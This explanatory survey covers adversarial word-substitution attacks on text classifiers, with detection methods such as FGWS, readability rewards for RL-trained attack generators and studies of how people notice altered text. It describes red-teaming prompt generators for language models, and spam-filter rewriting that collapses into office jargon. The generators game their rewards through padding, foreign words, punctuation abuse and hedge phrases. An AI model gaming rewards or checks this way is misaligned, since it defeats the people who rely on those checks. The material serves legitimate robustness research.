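Word-substitution generators mostly use real words, so a lexicon check misses them, but the words are often rare. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, use this to protect classifiers. Their method, FGWS, has three steps:

1. Mark every word whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold δ.
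2. Replace each marked word with the most frequent of its synonyms and nearest neighbours in an embedding space, provided that this is more frequent than the marked word.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text if confidence in the first prediction falls by more than a second threshold, γ.

In one example, a generator changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier labelled the altered phrase negative with 56% confidence. Every word in the altered phrase is in a good dictionary. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier labelled the result positive with 99.9% confidence.

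FGWS doesn't flag a text just for containing a rare word, because replacing the word also has to change the classifier's confidence. A review that calls a dull film "soporific" would pass if the classifier remains just as confident that the review is negative after FGWS substitutes "boring". FGWS is therefore less likely than a plain frequency threshold to reject text by someone with a large vocabulary.

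When FGWS protected RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, it caught 76% to 92% of the attacks on IMDb reviews, depending on the generator, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On one-sentence reviews, it caught 57% to 75% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered reviews. These false rejection rates are too high to justify blocking flagged text. A receiver could instead give the classifier the version with common words, which lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 percentage points for IMDb and 1.8 for the one-sentence reviews.

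Mozes and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in effect a lexicon check, that replaces only words absent from the training data. Its F1 was 0.38 against GeneticAttack on IMDb reviews with an older type of neural classifier, compared with 0.84 for FGWS. The frequency threshold may not account for the whole difference, because the simpler method picks replacements at random.

FGWS isn't designed for misspellings, and it may fail if the generator chooses replacements as common as the original words. Mozes and colleagues restricted the generators to such replacements, which made the attacks much weaker because the generators had fewer words to choose from. The researchers left open how well FGWS would detect the remaining attacks.

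### Real words in the wrong form or order

A lexicon check can't detect a real word in the wrong form, and sometimes a frequency threshold can't either. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a generator replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is ungrammatical there, but it occurs 22 times in the training data, while "impressed" occurs only 6 times.

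Checking word pairs exposes the fault, because neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurs in the training data. Lu and colleagues found that, across six generators, 91.3% of the adversarial examples had a lower average word frequency than their originals, and 93.5% had a lower average pair frequency. The improvement is small, and counting pairs has the same difficulty with rare but correct phrases as the n-gram model.

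A lexicon penalty depends only on which words a text contains, not on their order. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reverse both get a penalty of zero, as does any list of unrelated dictionary words. A search that relies only on a lexicon check for readability may therefore stop inventing words but still produce strings like "zoning tapping fiennes", if the lexicon includes the surname.

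### The six test sentences

These verdicts are inferred rather than measured. They assume a large general dictionary without surnames and, for the last column, a frequency threshold based on film reviews.

| Text | Unknown words | Hard lexicon check | Frequency threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | 0 of 4 | Passes | Probably flags "grates" |
| "among those peopleg" | 1 of 3 | Rejects | Flags "peopleg" |
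| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | 4 of 9 | Rejects | Flags at least "hourahead" and "ebiz" |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | 0 of 6 | Passes | May flag "motorbike" |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | 0 of 3 | Passes | May flag "Gargantuan" |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | 0 of 5 | Passes | May flag "Colorless" |

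"Peopleg" is the fault that a lexicon check handles best. A spelling corrector would find "people" and "peoples" one edit away and choose "people" because it is more common. Restoring the full stop needs a separate punctuation rule, because the program strips punctuation before looking up words.

The main fault of the string of office words is that they don't form a sentence, but the check rejects it only because the lexicon lacks two pieces of company jargon and a surname. If the lexicon came from the company's own email, it would probably contain all nine words and the string would pass.

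Chomsky's sentence passes with an American dictionary. One that listed only British spellings would reject it, because it would have "colourless" instead of "colorless".

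## Readability rewards in reinforcement learning

Most of the generators described so far start a new search for each text. A trained generator instead learns from many texts how to rewrite new ones. It learns through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Readability checks become part of the reward.

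### Training by policy gradient

A generator of this kind is a language model that gives every possible rewrite x′ of an original x a probability π(x′ | x). One training step works like this:

1. Sample a rewrite x′ from the generator.
2. Compute its reward r from the victim's output and the readability checks.
3. Subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the average reward for rewrites of that text.
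4. Adjust the generator's parameters to make x′ more probable if r − b is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The last step reduces the loss −(r − b) · log π(x′ | x). This method is called policy gradient, where "policy" means the generator's probabilities.

Suppose a generator can produce only two rewrites of a review. It picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the reward is 1 for A and 3 for B. The average reward, 1.6, serves as the baseline. If the generator samples A, the reward minus the baseline (r − b) is −0.6, and A becomes less probable. If it samples B, r − b is 1.4, and B becomes more probable. Both updates shift the generator towards B. Without the baseline, whichever rewrite was sampled would become more probable, because both rewards are positive, so seven steps in ten would favour A. The average step would be the same, but training would be much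 less stable.

The program uses the reward only as a number, so it needs no gradients from the victim model or the readability checks. A dictionary lookup or a grammar checker can therefore supply part of the reward.

### The terms of the reward

A typical reward has three parts:

R = victim error + Σ λᵢ · readabilityᵢ − β · [log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x)]

Victim error is usually the drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label, so the generator can learn from rewrites that lower this confidence without changing the predicted label.

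The readability terms in the reward can be any of the scores from the earlier sections. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) rewards similarity in both meaning and wording but has no term for fluency. *ReinforceBug* (2021) rewards similarity in meaning and penalizes spelling errors, grammar errors and the share of the text changed.

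Fluency rewards also appear outside adversarial work. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) trains a program to write questions about a text and uses each question's negative perplexity, minus a fixed baseline, as its reward. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a bad question can lose far more than a good one can gain. With a baseline of −50, a question with a perplexity of 40 scores +10 and one with a perplexity of 2,000 scores −1,950, which cancels out nearly 200 questions like the first. Replacing perplexity with its logarithm, cross-entropy, keeps the scores in a narrower range.

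The last part of the formula is the KL penalty. ρ is a reference model, usually the generator as it was before training, and the average of the bracket over many samples is the KL divergence between the two models. The term β · log ρ(x′ | x) scores fluency, because it is low for text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The term −β · log π(x′ | x) rewards variety, because it is low when the generator puts most of its probability on a few rewrites.

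Researchers emphasise different purposes of the penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, describe it as a way to keep text natural and avoid gibberish. (Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave.) Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, added it to stop their generator from collapsing onto a single high-scoring output.

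If training ran to its optimum, the generator would give each text a probability proportional to ρ(x′ | x) · exp(r/β), where r is the reward without the penalty. Suppose the reference model produces a certain strange text once in a million samples, and the text's reward is 1 higher than that of every other text. The weight β then determines how common the strange text becomes:

| β | Share of the trained generator's output |
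|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

A modest change in β can therefore make a rare fault appear in nearly all of the output. Perez and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a generator to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. With the weakest of three penalties, over 40% of its questions drew such replies, compared with 3.7% of questions from an untrained model, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible". The questions were still readable, so a fluency check would not have caught this.

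Hong and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty by raising β made their generator's prompts more varied but less effective, and no value they tried did well on both.

### Spam rewriting without a fluency term

Wong's 2017 experiment used a reward with neither a fluency term nor a KL penalty. It targeted a naive Bayes spam filter that was trained on email from the energy company Enron and classified 96% of messages correctly. Wong cut every message to 30 tokens and limited the vocabulary to 4,628 words, replacing all others with a marker for unknown words.

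The reward was

λ · P(not spam) + (1 − λ) · similarity,

with λ set to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. The similarity term was the cosine between the encodings of the original and the rewrite. The encoder came from a network that had learned only to reproduce Enron messages, and the generator started as a copy of that network, so at first it mostly repeated its input.

Early in training, the generator sensibly replaced or deleted some words typical of spam, such as "medication" and "prize", in the 1,717 spam messages. But the text was already deteriorating. For example, the generator turned "now we have more fresh version of program" into "we have have your version of programs", which raised the filter's probability of "not spam" only from 0.00008 to 0.002. None of these early rewrites reached the 0.5 needed to pass the filter.

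The output's meaning then drifted, especially at high values of λ, so that a message about an "easy way lottery" became one about "our teens health health promotions". Next, the generator produced strings of company jargon, including the test sentence that begins "consulting hourahead". Finally, in every run, it collapsed into repeating a few tokens within one to four passes through the training messages.

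The jargon followed from the design of the filter and the reward. A naive Bayes filter multiplies together a separate factor for each word. If "hourahead" is 50 times as common in office email as in spam, every occurrence multiplies the odds of "not spam" by 50, regardless of the words around it. The similarity term was too weak to outweigh this, as some illustrative figures show:

| Output | P(not spam) | Similarity | Reward, λ = 0.5 | Reward, λ = 0.95 |
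|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the spam | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| List of office words | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Even at the most cautious setting, a list of office words scores higher than a perfect copy. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way its designer did not intend.

Wong then tried the easier task of training on the 171 spam messages that the filter was least sure about. One rewrite raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.008 to 0.984 but ended in "president president ceo". These runs collapsed too. She suggested penalising repeated tokens, giving feedback before a message is complete, moving gradually from easy messages to hard ones, and training a second model to tell human text from machine text. The last would have been the only direct reward for natural writing.

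### Making readability a condition of any reward

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, dealt with both weaknesses. Their generator starts as a paraphrasing model, so its first outputs are mostly good English, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that model. A rewrite also earns nothing unless it passes every test:

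- An entailment model gives less than a 0.2 probability that the rewrite contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings is at least 0.8.
- A model trained to judge linguistic acceptability gives the rewrite a probability of at least 0.5.
- The lengths of the two texts differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The rewrite does not start or end with a contrast phrase such as "however", unless the original does.

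A rewrite that passes receives a reward of 35 times the drop in the victim's confidence, capped at 10. The office-word string would score zero because it fails a test, however much it lowers the victim's confidence. The baseline is the average reward for rewrites of the same text, so a zero counts against a rewrite whenever others have passed. If none passed, all would score zero and the generator would learn nothing from the reward. Starting from a good paraphraser makes that less likely.

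The KL penalty is mild by comparison. It is averaged over tokens and has a weight of 0.4. If the generator made every token in a rewrite 100 times as probable as the original paraphraser did, the penalty would be 0.4 × log 100, or about 1.8, while the reward can reach 10.

At test time the generator writes 48 candidates for each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes all the tests and changes the victim's label. Roth and colleagues applied the same tests to several word-substitution searches:

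| Method | Film reviews | Financial news | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 11.3% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 50.9% | 52 and 72 |
| Most successful search | 93.9% | 91.2% | 976 and 1,331 |
| Trained generator | 85.5% | 88.1% | 48 |

The trained generator's count of 48 queries excludes those used in training. After each pass through the 2,972 training reviews, the program scores 48 candidates per review, about 143,000 in all, to update the baselines. Training therefore saves queries only if an attacker has a great many texts to rewrite. The results also varied considerably between runs, and the table gives the best of three.

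### Exploits that passed the tests

Three of the paper's authors judged rewrites of 41 financial news items without knowing which method had produced them. The correct label of the original still applied to 59% of the trained generator's examples, compared with 50% for the most successful search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. In the type of run they judged, the trained generator fooled the classifier on about 80% of the news items. If an attacker picked one successful example for each of those items, slightly fewer than half of all items would yield an example that also kept its label.

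So about two in five examples changed the label despite passing tests for contradiction and similarity. One news item reported that a company would cut up to ten jobs, and a candidate rewrite was "The company will benefit from reducing ten jobs." The two don't contradict each other, but an investor could well read the second as good news.

Roth and colleagues also list behaviours that appeared during training. Their example is a review of the film *Safe Conduct*, which "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The last column below is an inference about which test ought to reject each behaviour:

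| Behaviour | Example | Test that should reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "bull's-eye and and and and and and" | Acceptability |
| Dropped grammar | "safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye" | Acceptability |
| Foreign words | "however ambitieux et well-intentioned" | Acceptability |
| Phone numbers | The same number twice at the end | Perhaps acceptability |
| Very short text | "safe conduct." | Length |
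| Contradiction | "hit the entertainment bull's-eye" | Contradiction |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | Contradiction |
| Contrast phrase | "nonetheless" at the end | Contrast phrase |

Some of these failed the tests and earned no reward, while others passed. The researchers added the rules on length and contrast phrases only after seeing the generator exploit the lack of them.

Some of the generator's outputs got around the second rule. All eight published candidates from one version of the trained generator for a review complaining of "unlikable characters" end with "but there is something" or a cut-off form of it. The phrase softens the criticism much as "nonetheless" would, but evidently isn't on the list of banned phrases. It also leaves the sentence unfinished, which the acceptability test is supposed to prevent.

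In a test on classifying questions, the generator made a subtler error when it changed "What do the Japanese call Japan?" to "How do the Japanese call Japan?", a typical mistake among English learners. The paper nevertheless describes its rewrites in this test as linguistically correct.

### Gibberish classifiers and punctuation

A gibberish classifier is a model trained to recognise unreadable text. The public one that Hong and colleagues used distinguishes clean text from three kinds of gibberish:

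- noise, such as random letters
- word salad, such as "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai"
- mild gibberish, such as "Madhur study in a teacher"

They subtracted the classifier's probability of gibberish from the reward, so the penalty ran from 0 to 1.

Their KL penalty, with a weight of only 0.001, was too weak to prevent gibberish. Suppose the generator always produced the same string of 20 tokens, and the reference model gave each of them a probability of 1 in 50,000. The KL penalty would be 0.001 × 20 × log 50,000, or about 0.2. The reward for a harmful reply could reach 1, so the generator could still gain from gibberish that elicited one.

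Hong and colleagues found the gibberish penalty easy to optimise, and every method they trained brought it down to about 0.1. They took this to mean that most of the text was not gibberish. But they measured the penalty with the same classifier they had used to train the generators, so a low penalty is weak evidence that people would find the text readable. One of the published prompts, "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?", is grammatical but makes little sense.

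In *GenBreak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later trained a generator of prompts for image-generating models. Its reward included the same classifier's gibberish penalty and several terms for variety, one of which favoured prompts that shared few word sequences with recent ones. After long training, the generator began to scatter punctuation marks through its prompts. Extra marks easily break up shared sequences, and the classifier often failed to flag the resulting prompts as gibberish.

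Wang and colleagues responded with a penalty of 1 for any prompt that broke one of three rules:

- The prompt may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation.
- Two punctuation marks may not stand next to each other.
- The prompt must contain at least one word, and the number of punctuation marks, not counting commas, may not exceed 30% of the number of words.

They report that this stopped the abuse. Simple rules work well here because the fault is easy to define, and a generator loses little by avoiding ellipses and other legitimate double marks. The same rules would be a poor filter for incoming messages because they would reject "Wait! Why?", which has two marks for two words, and any sentence that ends with a full stop inside quotation marks.

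### A similarity reward with a weight of zero

*RL-ATTACK*, the source of "peopleg", has a reward much like Wong's:

r = α · (drop in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) · similarity,

where the Universal Sentence Encoder measures the similarity. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in their final version, so the similarity term has no effect on training. The reward contains no fluency or spelling term either. The generator may change at most three tokens per text, and this limit is the main thing that keeps its output close to the original.

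It does well by the usual measures. It cut BERT classifiers' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another to 0.8–2.0%, while changing only 3–5% of the tokens, compared with 15–19% for TextFooler. Its similarity scores were 0.65–0.73, compared with TextFooler's 0.45–0.58. But such scores are weak evidence that the changed tokens form real words.

Training contributed less than these results suggest. The same search with an untrained BERT model proposing the tokens left accuracy at 2.1% to 5.7%. In a separate test on chatbot prompts, Chen and colleagues tried eleven values of α from 0 to 1 and found no consistent effect on attack success, even though at α = 0 the reward depends only on similarity and not on the victim. The test used only 50 prompts, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but these results give no evidence that giving similarity some weight would have weakened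 the attack.

Chen and colleagues name the lack of an explicit grammaticality constraint as a limitation but propose no remedy. A similarity term might not have prevented "peopleg", which differs from "people" by only one letter. A spelling penalty like the one in *ReinforceBug* directly targets such misspellings.

### Why readability scores become targets

A check that works well on ordinary text can fail badly on text selected for fooling a victim. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are readable. The victim errs on 1% of the readable candidates and on half of the unreadable ones. A readability check then passes 95% of readable text and only 2% of unreadable text:

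| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 9,900 |
| Fool the victim | 1 | 4,950 |
| Also pass the check | about 1 | 99 |

The check rejects 98% of unreadable text, yet about 99% of the successful examples are unreadable. Policy gradient then makes similar texts more probable, so the next batch contains more unreadable text that the check accepts. The check's average accuracy matters less than whether the generator can produce any unreadable text that passes it.

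Each kind of readability score has its own flaws. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) confirms that repetitive text scores very well on perplexity, so a generator rewarded for low perplexity could learn to repeat itself. Rewards from a language-model judge have similar flaws. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models that, when trained directly on such judgements, began to insert non-English tokens into English stories, much as the generator of Roth and colleagues inserted French. One such model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 during training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) indicates that rewards learned from people's judgements have flaws too.

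The measure of victim error can also be wrong. In one case, a chatbot answered the question about being a doctor by politely explaining that a language model can't become one. The classifier that Hong and colleagues used gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic, so the generator received a high reward even though neither the prompt nor the reply was a real failure.

Combining several scores helps if they make different mistakes, because an unreadable text then has to score well on all of them to get a high reward. The punctuation rules helped in this way by catching text that the gibberish classifier missed. But each added term needs a weight, unless it is a hard constraint like the tests in the all-or-nothing reward.

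Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that designers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they optimise. *SAGA* (2026), which trains language models to write better Icelandic, Danish and other languages, applies this idea by computing the reward with one parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, and checking the results with a second parser trained on other data. The researchers flag a model for gaming the reward if the share of sentences the first parser accepts exceeds the second parser's quality score by more than 0.20. They also flag it if its vocabulary becomes much less varied. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which uses the same gibberish classifier as *GenBreak*, also uses a separate classifier to test for over-optimisation, but for harmful replies, not readability.

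A second check like this stays independent only while nobody optimises against it. Wahi points out that the same problem arises when people select among outputs or revise a prompt, even if the model's parameters don't change. If researchers keep adjusting a reward until the second parser accepts the outputs, they are gradually optimising for that parser too. The searches in earlier sections likewise exploit the errors of a similarity threshold or grammar checker without any training.

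### The six test sentences

The verdicts here are inferred rather than measured. Those in the first column are based on the tests for contradiction, similarity and acceptability that Roth and colleagues used, and those in the last column are based on the three punctuation rules from *GenBreak*.

| Text | All-or-nothing reward | Gibberish classifier | Punctuation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | Probably zero | Probably mild gibberish | Passes |
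| "among those peopleg" | Uncertain | Uncertain | Passes |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Zero | Word salad | Passes |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Probably zero | Probably clean | Passes |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | May earn a reward | Probably clean | Passes |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | No original | Uncertain | Passes |

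All six texts pass the punctuation rules because none of them misuses punctuation. The gibberish classifier doesn't need the original text, so it can also run at the receiver, but for the same reason it can't detect that "motorbike" replaced "ride".

Either of the first two checks would probably have stopped Wong's generator from producing the office-word string. A strong enough KL penalty might also have worked, because the generator started out copying ordinary messages and would have given such a string a very low probability. But her filter would still have rewarded office words, so the generator might have learned to work them into grammatical sentences unrelated to the original message. Only the similarity and contradiction tests compare a rewrite with its original, so they would have had to catch those sentences.

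## Training and testing with human feedback

A hand-built readability reward can only approximate how people would judge a text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the readability part of the reward from people. Raters compare texts, a model learns to predict their choices, and the generator trains with the model's scores as reward.

### From choices to scores

For an adversarial text generator, the procedure would run as follows:

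1. Sample two rewrites of the same original from the generator.
2. Show both to several people and ask which one reads better.
3. Repeat this for thousands of originals and fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to the choices.
4. Train the generator by policy gradient, with the reward model's score as the readability term and a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.
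5. Collect new comparisons of the generator's latest rewrites, and update the reward model.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model. If texts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer "a grating, lanky flick" to "a grates, lanky flick". The odds are 9 to 1, so the best-fitting scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. If three quarters of raters prefer "a grates, lanky flick" to some third text, their scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. The formula predicts that 96% of raters would prefer "a grating, lanky flick" to the third text, even if nobody has compared them.

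Training minimises the average of −log P over people's choices. When a rater chose A, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.11 if A's score is 2.2 higher.

The formula assumes that all texts lie on one scale, which may not be true. Suppose half the raters care most about spelling and the other half about natural word choice. "Among those peopleg" and "Gargantuan character interaction" might then get equal votes and equal scores. The scores would be the same if every rater had tossed a coin, so the reward model can't distinguish firm disagreement from indifference.

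### Training against the scores

Because only differences between scores have a meaning, it makes sense to measure each rewrite x′ against its original x:

R = victim error + λ · [r(x′) − r(x)] − β · [log π(x′ | x) − log ρ(x′ | x)],

where π is the generator, ρ is the reference model and the last term is the KL penalty. With λ = 0.2, a rewrite that lowers the victim's confidence by 0.6 and the readability score by 2.2 earns 0.16 before the KL penalty. A rewrite that lowers them by 0.4 and 0.5 earns 0.30, so training favours it. Without the victim term, the generator would learn to write well but not to fool anything.

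Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as a response to the computing cost and unstable training that reward models bring. As *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025) sets out, DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model. If a rater prefers rewrite a to rewrite b, the loss is

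−log σ( β · log[π(a | x)/ρ(a | x)] − β · log[π(b | x)/ρ(b | x)] ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A text's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the generator and its probability under the reference model. The constant β controls how far the generator has to move from the reference model. With β = 0.1, predicting a 90% preference for text a requires the ratio of the two texts' probabilities to change by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For texts of 20 tokens, that is a factor of 3 per token.

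If people judge only readability, DPO trains a good paraphraser, whether or not the paraphrases fool the victim. To avoid this, a researcher could restrict the comparisons to pairs in which both rewrites fool the victim, or rank the pairs by a score that includes victim error.

### No generator found that learned from human readability ratings

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no adversarial text generator trained on people's readability ratings, but two searches are too few to show that none exists. Roth and colleagues called their automatic tests proxies for human preferences and left the use of actual preferences to future work. The generator in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) also learns from automatic rewards, one for lowering the classifier's confidence and one for keeping the original and the rewrite such that each implies the other.

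In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) use preference learning to train a generator of prompts that draw unsafe text from language models. They chose identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, because they wanted a reward with several parts. A formula ranks each pair of candidates using a safety classifier's scores and the prompt's probability under the target model, so no person compares the texts.

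Hardy and colleagues' generator drew unsafe text in 39% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative. Its prompts had a typical perplexity of 39, compared with 21 for an untrained model's prompts and 72 for a set written by people. Ranking prompts by low perplexity would therefore put the machine-written prompts above the human ones. They acknowledge that probability and fluency are different.

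*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes an attack framework that draws on user studies for both its construction and its evaluation, and calls it the first to do so. Tonni and colleagues came closest to RLHF. They fitted a scorer to human ratings of suspicion and used it as a hard constraint in a search, but did not train a generator on it.

### How readily people notice altered text

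Most papers that introduce an attack test it with very few human raters. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, list two raters for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack and 20 for GeneticAttack. Their own study tested nine word-substitution attacks with 378 participants, 200 of them paid. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant judged five altered and five original texts one at a time, then four more altered texts, first alone and then beside their originals.

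Tonni and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate about 3,000 film-review sentences for suspicion, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). A fifth of the sentences were originals, and the rest came from TextFooler, BAE, GeneticAttack and a generator that edits characters.

| | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tonni and colleagues |
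|---|---|---|
| Answer counted as suspicion | "Computer-altered", in a choice of two | 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Altered texts suspected | 60.3% | 27% |
| Original texts suspected | 21.4% | 17% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 21% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 35% |

The studies disagree on both the overall rate and which of the two attacks looks worse. The overall rates probably differ partly because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words for most attacks. Their sample therefore had a larger share of heavily altered texts than an attack normally produces, and suspicion rose with the number of altered words.

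Tonni and colleagues point out that if every score above 1 counts as suspicious, 71% of their altered texts are suspicious, which is closer to the 60% in the other study. But 61% of the originals are then suspicious too, so the change doesn't reconcile the results.

Raters' expectations had a smaller effect. In a follow-up survey of 750 sentences, Tonni and colleagues told raters, truthfully, that altered sentences outnumbered real ones. The average suspicion score rose from 2.35 to 2.60, and raters still found the character edits and BAE the most suspicious.

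People are worse at finding the altered words. Participants who correctly judged a text to be computer-altered identified 45% of its changed words, or 52% when told how many words had changed. The task is probably harder in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, readers had difficulty finding synonym substitutions in scientific papers even when they knew about the attack.

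### Choosing the question

Asking whether two texts are similar draws more favourable answers than asking whether a change preserves the meaning, as Morris and colleagues warned. The choice of question can also change which attack looks best. These are some of the results from Dyrmishi and colleagues, with clarity and meaning rated from 1 to 4:

| Source of text | Readers chose the correct label | Suspected | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
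|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.7 |

Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's but misjudged their sentiment far more often. A generator trained only to avoid suspicion could therefore learn to write convincing reviews with the wrong label.

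Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but 26% of those they found very clear. Automatic similarity scores predict suspicion poorly. Tonni and colleagues compared participants' ratings with eleven such scores and found no correlation stronger than 0.14 in either direction.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that grammar errors do not make a text more suspicious, but this surprising result may come from a mistake in coding the answers. In their reported figures, participants suspected 44.6% of texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of texts without them. However, the questionnaire asks, "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that a text has *no* errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as "has errors", participants actually suspected ungrammatical texts much more often.

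Other results support this explanation. CLARE has the highest reported error rate when readers see its texts alone (53.8%) but the lowest rate of added errors when they also see the originals (16.4%). BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern, with 23.7% for texts alone and 55.4% alongside the originals. Reversing the answers for texts shown alone would make the two measures consistent for both attacks. It would also remove a conflict with LanguageTool, which found more errors in texts with more altered words, while participants seemed to report fewer.

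For a readability reward, the results suggest showing raters two rewrites without the original and asking which is easier to understand. Other requirements need their own questions:

- Label: show the rewrite alone and ask for the label, for instance whether the review is positive or negative.
- Meaning: show the rewrite beside its original and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning.
- Grammar: show the rewrite alone and ask raters to mark any errors, which avoids an ambiguous "yes".
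- Suspicion: mix altered and unaltered texts and ask whether a computer altered each one.

### When people write the attacks

If people could easily write good adversarial examples by swapping words, a generator could learn from their examples as well as from their ratings. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues asked 43 people to attack a film-review classifier and collected 170 usable attempts. The interface coloured the words that most influenced the classifier and showed the classifier's new prediction after each submitted change.

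The participants fooled the classifier in 86% of attempts when they could use any word, but in only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Even with that requirement, LanguageTool, which misses many grammatical errors, found new ones in 34.7% of their texts.

A separate group of 240 people then rated the texts, half of them for sentiment and half for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table covers only successful examples that kept their original sentiment:

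| Who altered the review | Average loss of naturalness | Average queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 0.20 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 0.17 | 140,956 |
| GeneticAttack | −0.16 | 3,558 |

None of the machine attacks produced examples that differed significantly in naturalness from the human ones. But there were few human examples, because so many of people's successful attacks changed the sentiment, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. People needed far fewer queries, although this count leaves out the queries the interface used to colour the words.

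The poor human results may be due more to the limits of word substitution than to people's ability. A writer who may change only single words can't restructure a sentence to fit a new word, and Mozes and colleagues suggest letting people rephrase whole passages.

In *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, You and Lowd (2022) split the work between a program and a person. The program identifies influential words and can suggest replacements, and the person chooses one or types another. For "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer", the automatic attack produced "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer", while a person working with the program wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also fooled the classifier. In a pilot with 532 examples, those involving a person scored higher for grammar and plausibility. But You and Lowd made and rated the examples themselves, so the scores are weak evidence.

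People and language models also rewrite whole statements differently. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), language-model rewrites raised an automatic tone score by 15 points on average, while human rewrites lowered it by 1. Training on human preferences might reduce such shifts in tone, but only if raters notice and dislike them.

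### Cost and disagreement

Tonni and colleagues paid 13 US cents per rating, assuming each would take a minute. Their 3,715 ratings cost about $480 before any platform fees. If comparing two texts takes twice as long, 10,000 pairs with three raters each would cost about $7,800.

That is affordable for a laboratory, but having people score text directly during training would cost much more. Roth and colleagues' generator scores about 143,000 candidates after each pass through its film reviews. At 13 cents each, human scoring would cost about $18,600 per pass. A reward model avoids this expense by generalising from a limited set of human judgements.

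Writing examples takes longer than rating them. Mozes and colleagues expected their tasks to take less than an hour and paid $12.40 per person, but the final task alone averaged 111 minutes.

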